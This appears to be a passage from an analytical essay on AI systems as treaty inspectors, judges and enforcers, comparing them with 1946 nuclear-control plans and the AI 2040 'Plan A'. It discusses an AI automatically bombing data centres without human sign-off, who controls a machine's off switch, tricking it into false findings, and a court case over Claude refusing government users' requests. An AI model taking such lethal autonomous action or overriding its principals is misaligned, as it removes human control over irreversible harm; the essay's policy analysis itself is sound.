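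Both sides would have to trust the chips inside a machine enforcer. *If you can't trust then verify* describes how each side feared that the other's spy agency would hide something in a shared design, although each trusted chips made in its own country. According to the paper, jointly trusted chips are probably a non-starter, but adversaries can agree to physical inspection.

One-word answers can also reveal a lot if a rival chooses the questions. Suppose a country is divided into 1,024 zones, one of which contains a secret mine. A rival that can keep asking which half of the remaining zones contains the mine will find it after ten answers. The treaty would have to set the questions in advance and allow very few.

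An accusation without published evidence is also hard to act on. Other governments would have to risk a war over a factory they had never seen, relying only on the machine's finding. Publishing the evidence would reveal the secrets after all. The treaty could allow the machine to release evidence only after it found a violation. This would protect the secrets of a state that kept the agreement, as long as the machine made no mistakes and nobody could trick it into a false finding.

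### The veto and the missing troops

Russia ended an investigation in Syria by vetoing its renewal. A machine that only inspects could avoid this if the treaty set no expiry date. McCloy and Zorin made a similar concession in 1961, when they agreed on inspection "without veto".

If the machine's findings were binding, a violator could not block the verdict, which is half of what Baruch wanted. But a treaty could achieve the same thing with a majority vote, and the Soviet Union would have lost the protection of its veto either way. A binding verdict also does not ensure that states will send troops to enforce it, as the Rhineland crisis of 1936 showed.

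Only a machine that imposes penalties deals with this problem. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that governments with different values could together design AI systems that embody a compromise and give those systems the power to enforce it, including military power. They present this as a possible solution to commitment problems, in which two sides would both gain from a deal but neither can trust the other to keep it once conditions change. If the machine works as designed, nobody has to decide later whether to keep the deal. They also warn that a very stable institution with badly chosen and inflexible values could itself be a catastrophe.

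The most detailed recent proposal leaves the punishment to governments. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* sets out "Plan A", a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to delay superintelligence, AI that is smarter than people in every way, until 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its six authors, says in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that each country's new chips would stop working unless the other country kept sending them a code. The Americans would also build their new data centres in a country such as Mongolia, and the Chinese in one such as Canada, so that each side could destroy the other's data centres without attacking its homeland. The scenario calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

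Under Plan A, neither government would have to wait for others to send troops, but each would still have to decide to punish cheating. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson doubts that they would. Fear of retaliation, which discourages nuclear powers from attacking first, would here discourage the victim from punishing a cheat, because the victim would lose its own data centres in return. Davidson calculates that in the scenario's 2040 China has a bit more than half as much computing power as the United States. If each destroyed what the other had built under the deal, only the reserves kept outside it would remain, and China would have about a tenth as much as the United States.

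Delay would also be more dangerous than in 1946, when the consultants hoped for a year's warning. Under Plan A the world keeps building chips while holding back research. Davidson estimates that if the deal collapsed in 2033, AI could improve itself 25 times faster than it would have without the deal, so a few days of hesitation might be fatal. He therefore suggests programming highly reliable AI systems to bomb data centres when they detect a violation, "without needing human sign-off".

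Kokotajlo replies that the penalty is meant to be painful, so that nobody uses it over a tariff, and that governments would accept the pain to stop something they feared more. He concedes that they might be "too chicken" if the danger seemed small. His answer is convincing for a blatant violation, but Davidson's objection is stronger when the violation is in doubt, as it often would be with AI research. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, points out that radar can show a missile launch, whereas experts would argue about whether a research programme was dangerous.

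An automatic penalty would end the hesitation, but it would need a very low error rate, because the system would bomb a country's data centres without a council to dismiss false alarms. Suppose a machine checks two law-abiding countries every month for ten years, giving 240 verdicts. If one verdict in 100 is a false accusation, there is a 91 per cent chance of at least one in that time. To cut that chance to 1 per cent, the machine could make only about one such error in 24,000 verdicts. Testers would need some 72,000 realistic trials without a mistake to be 95 per cent confident that the error rate was that low.

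### Host states and the order of steps

Unlike a reactor, which an army can seize, software can run in many countries at once, so a host country would gain little by capturing one building. The machine's sensors, chips and weapons would still be vulnerable. Cutting off its sensors would at least be an obvious breach, much like expelling the Atomic Development Authority's engineers. If the machine had bombers, a host country could seize them as easily as it could have seized the ones Tardieu proposed, unless electronic locks made them useless.

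Under Plan A, the threat to a data centre comes partly from the country that hosts it. Kokotajlo expects some countries to want foreign data centres because they would gain the power to destroy them. Mongolia, for example, could then threaten American chips for reasons of its own. Davidson adds that if Europe caught up, it might put some of its data centres within China's reach and others within America's, and the United States would have to trust China to deal with those within China's reach.

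Machines could do more to resolve disagreement over the order of steps. A machine that revealed only whether a country was complying would make it much less risky for a closed country to accept inspection first. If the machine also judged compliance, it could certify the end of each stage. Moscow would then not have to wait for a hostile majority to tell the Americans to disarm, and Washington would not face a Soviet veto.

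Better analysis cannot recover evidence that no longer exists. If a country had once made material for 1,000 bombs, it could still hide enough for ten even if a machine cut the uncertainty in its records to 1 per cent, and ten bombs would matter enormously in a disarmed world. Computing power is easier to count because most of it is concentrated in a few kinds of site. Kokotajlo's team estimates that large data centres hold about 99 per cent of the computing power useful for AI progress.

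Letting the machine impose a penalty would create a new problem, because governments would have to give it the power to harm them before they had seen it handle a real dispute. If they kept enough force to resist it until they trusted it, it could not make them comply in the meantime. The 1962 American plan had the same problem with its peace force.

### Who trains, updates and stops the machine

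The United States government has already had such a dispute with an American supplier. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and eventually excluded Anthropic as a supply-chain risk.

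On 25 September 2026, two of three D.C. Circuit judges upheld the exclusion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They noted that the company builds restrictions into Claude that had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A disagreement over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad had also left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would "perform as needed and intended". In August, a federal judge in San Francisco had found a separate designation under a different law unlawful.

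The ruling concerns what a government may refuse to buy and does not directly affect treaties. Still, a government that considers an American company's influence over the company's own model a security risk would be very unlikely to accept the verdicts of a model trained in China, and the Chinese government has at least as much reason to reject those of an American model.

Each government could build its own machine instead. If both machines had to find a violation, a government could restore the veto by building a lenient one. If one finding were enough, either government could convict the other whenever it liked. A third machine could break the tie, but the two governments would have to agree on who built it.

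Governments would also have to agree on updates to the machine. It would need new training to recognise new dangers, just as the Atomic Development Authority would have needed its own weapons research. If every update required unanimity, a state that had learned to fool the current version could block the next one. If a majority could approve updates, governments would again have to argue over how many votes each should have. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose ways to stop a system's values from drifting, such as consulting a freshly reset copy in unfamiliar cases or taking a majority vote among copies with different experiences. These methods could catch a copy that had changed, but probably not a fault that all the copies had from the start.

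Plan A leaves the question of votes open. It has no single global regulator, and in one episode the American president and Xi Jinping "bargain and threaten" over a Chinese company's research until both countries ban it. The critique of the plan objects that governments would want to know how they would settle disputes before putting their economies at each other's mercy, and that any procedure acceptable to Washington would tend to be unacceptable to Beijing. A member of the team behind the scenario replied that they had debated how much structure to impose, and that even a loose arrangement would be better than none. A machine judge could not work under so loose an arrangement, because governments would have to write down the rule it applied.

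Someone also has to control the machine's off switch. If each great power can use it alone, each has a veto over everything the machine does. If they must all agree, any power that benefits from a malfunction can keep the machine running. If nobody can use it, nobody can correct the machine's mistakes.

### Human control and ratification

Governments have recently promised to keep people in charge of AI. According to China's account of the talks between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America (November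 2026).

A machine that only inspects is easily compatible with these statements, and one that gives binding verdicts might be if people could appeal them. The automatic bombing of data centres that Davidson describes contradicts the statements.

Any version would also need a treaty, and in many countries a vote in parliament. Legislators might accept a sealed instrument more easily than foreign inspectors, but they would probably be much more reluctant to give a machine power over their country's economy or armed forces. Herriot had mocked the European army's independent commissioners as "robots", and a treaty that gave such power to machines would invite the same objection. The monitoring could also meet domestic opposition. The critique of Plan A complains that the plan's taps on data centres would let governments read most of what people ask AI systems. Plan A itself puts the chance of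 its deal, or something like it, at only 5 to 20 per cent.

The judgements in the table are inferences, and they assume that the machine works about as well as its designers intend.

| Obstacle | Machine only inspects | Machine also judges | Machine also imposes the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased staff | Replaced by doubts about training | Replaced, and vague rules still leave political choices | Replaced, with more at stake in each error |
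| Disclosure of secrets | Reduced | Reduced, though a binding verdict may need published evidence | Reduced, with the same limit |
| Veto | Removed for investigations, unchanged for punishment | Removed for the verdict, unchanged for punishment | Replaced by control of the off switch |
| Slow or refused contributions | Unchanged | Unchanged | Removed for penalties the machine controls, unchanged if the penalty needs national troops |
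| Seizure by the host state | Reduced for software, unchanged for sensors | Reduced for software, unchanged for sensors | Unchanged for weapons and chips, unless locks make them useless |
| Order of steps | Reduced | Reduced further, because the machine can certify each stage | Replaced by the question of when to give it power |
| Voting power | Unchanged | Replaced by disputes over rules and updates | Replaced by the same disputes |
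| Ratification | Reduced a little | Unchanged | Unchanged, and probably harder |

### The 1946 uranium survey with a machine

The Acheson–Lilienthal plan began with a survey that would have shown the Americans where Soviet uranium was before they gave up any bombs. A machine that both governments trusted could instead have reported to each only whether the other was complying.

A machine that conceals the locations of mines would have required a different agreement, because the Atomic Development Authority was going to run the mines and so had to know where they were. It would suit an agreement in which each country runs its own mines and puts all the ore in sealed stores. The machine would compare the amount mined with the amount stored and report monthly whether the country was complying.

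A machine enforcer would have needed readings from the whole Soviet Union, including regions where Moscow said there were no uranium mines. American technicians installing the sensors would have learned where the mines were, while Soviet technicians working alone could have left out an area that had one. One possible solution would have been to put sealed instruments that could detect tampering on Soviet aircraft, with no Americans on board, and let the machine choose the routes.

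If that had worked, it would have answered much of Henry Wallace's objection that Moscow had to show its only two cards, its research and its uranium deposits, at the start. The Americans would have learned little about either. If the deal had collapsed after a year, they would still have had their bombs and know-how, but no map of Soviet mines.

Stalin would still have had to stop building a bomb, which he would almost certainly have refused to do. Soviet work continued throughout the UN talks, so an accurate machine would probably have detected a violation in its first month. Stalin would therefore most likely have kept the machine out, but he could no longer have justified this by saying that inspection was a cover for spying.

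If Stalin had let the machine in and cheated, Washington would have had more than two years' notice of the Soviet test of August 1949, but it would not have known where to look. A treaty that released the location after a violation would have given American bombers a target, so Stalin would have feared a false report. Either way, Truman would have had to choose between threatening war and letting the programme continue.

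The machine would also have monitored the United States. Reliable reports might have given Truman some of the assurance he wanted before disarming. But American officials also wanted the bomb as a counterweight to the Soviet army, and a uranium agreement would not have reduced that army.

A binding verdict from the machine would have added little, since both governments would already have known the answer. To punish violations, the machine would have needed a weapon that a great power feared. In 1946 that meant atomic bombs, which only the United States could have supplied.
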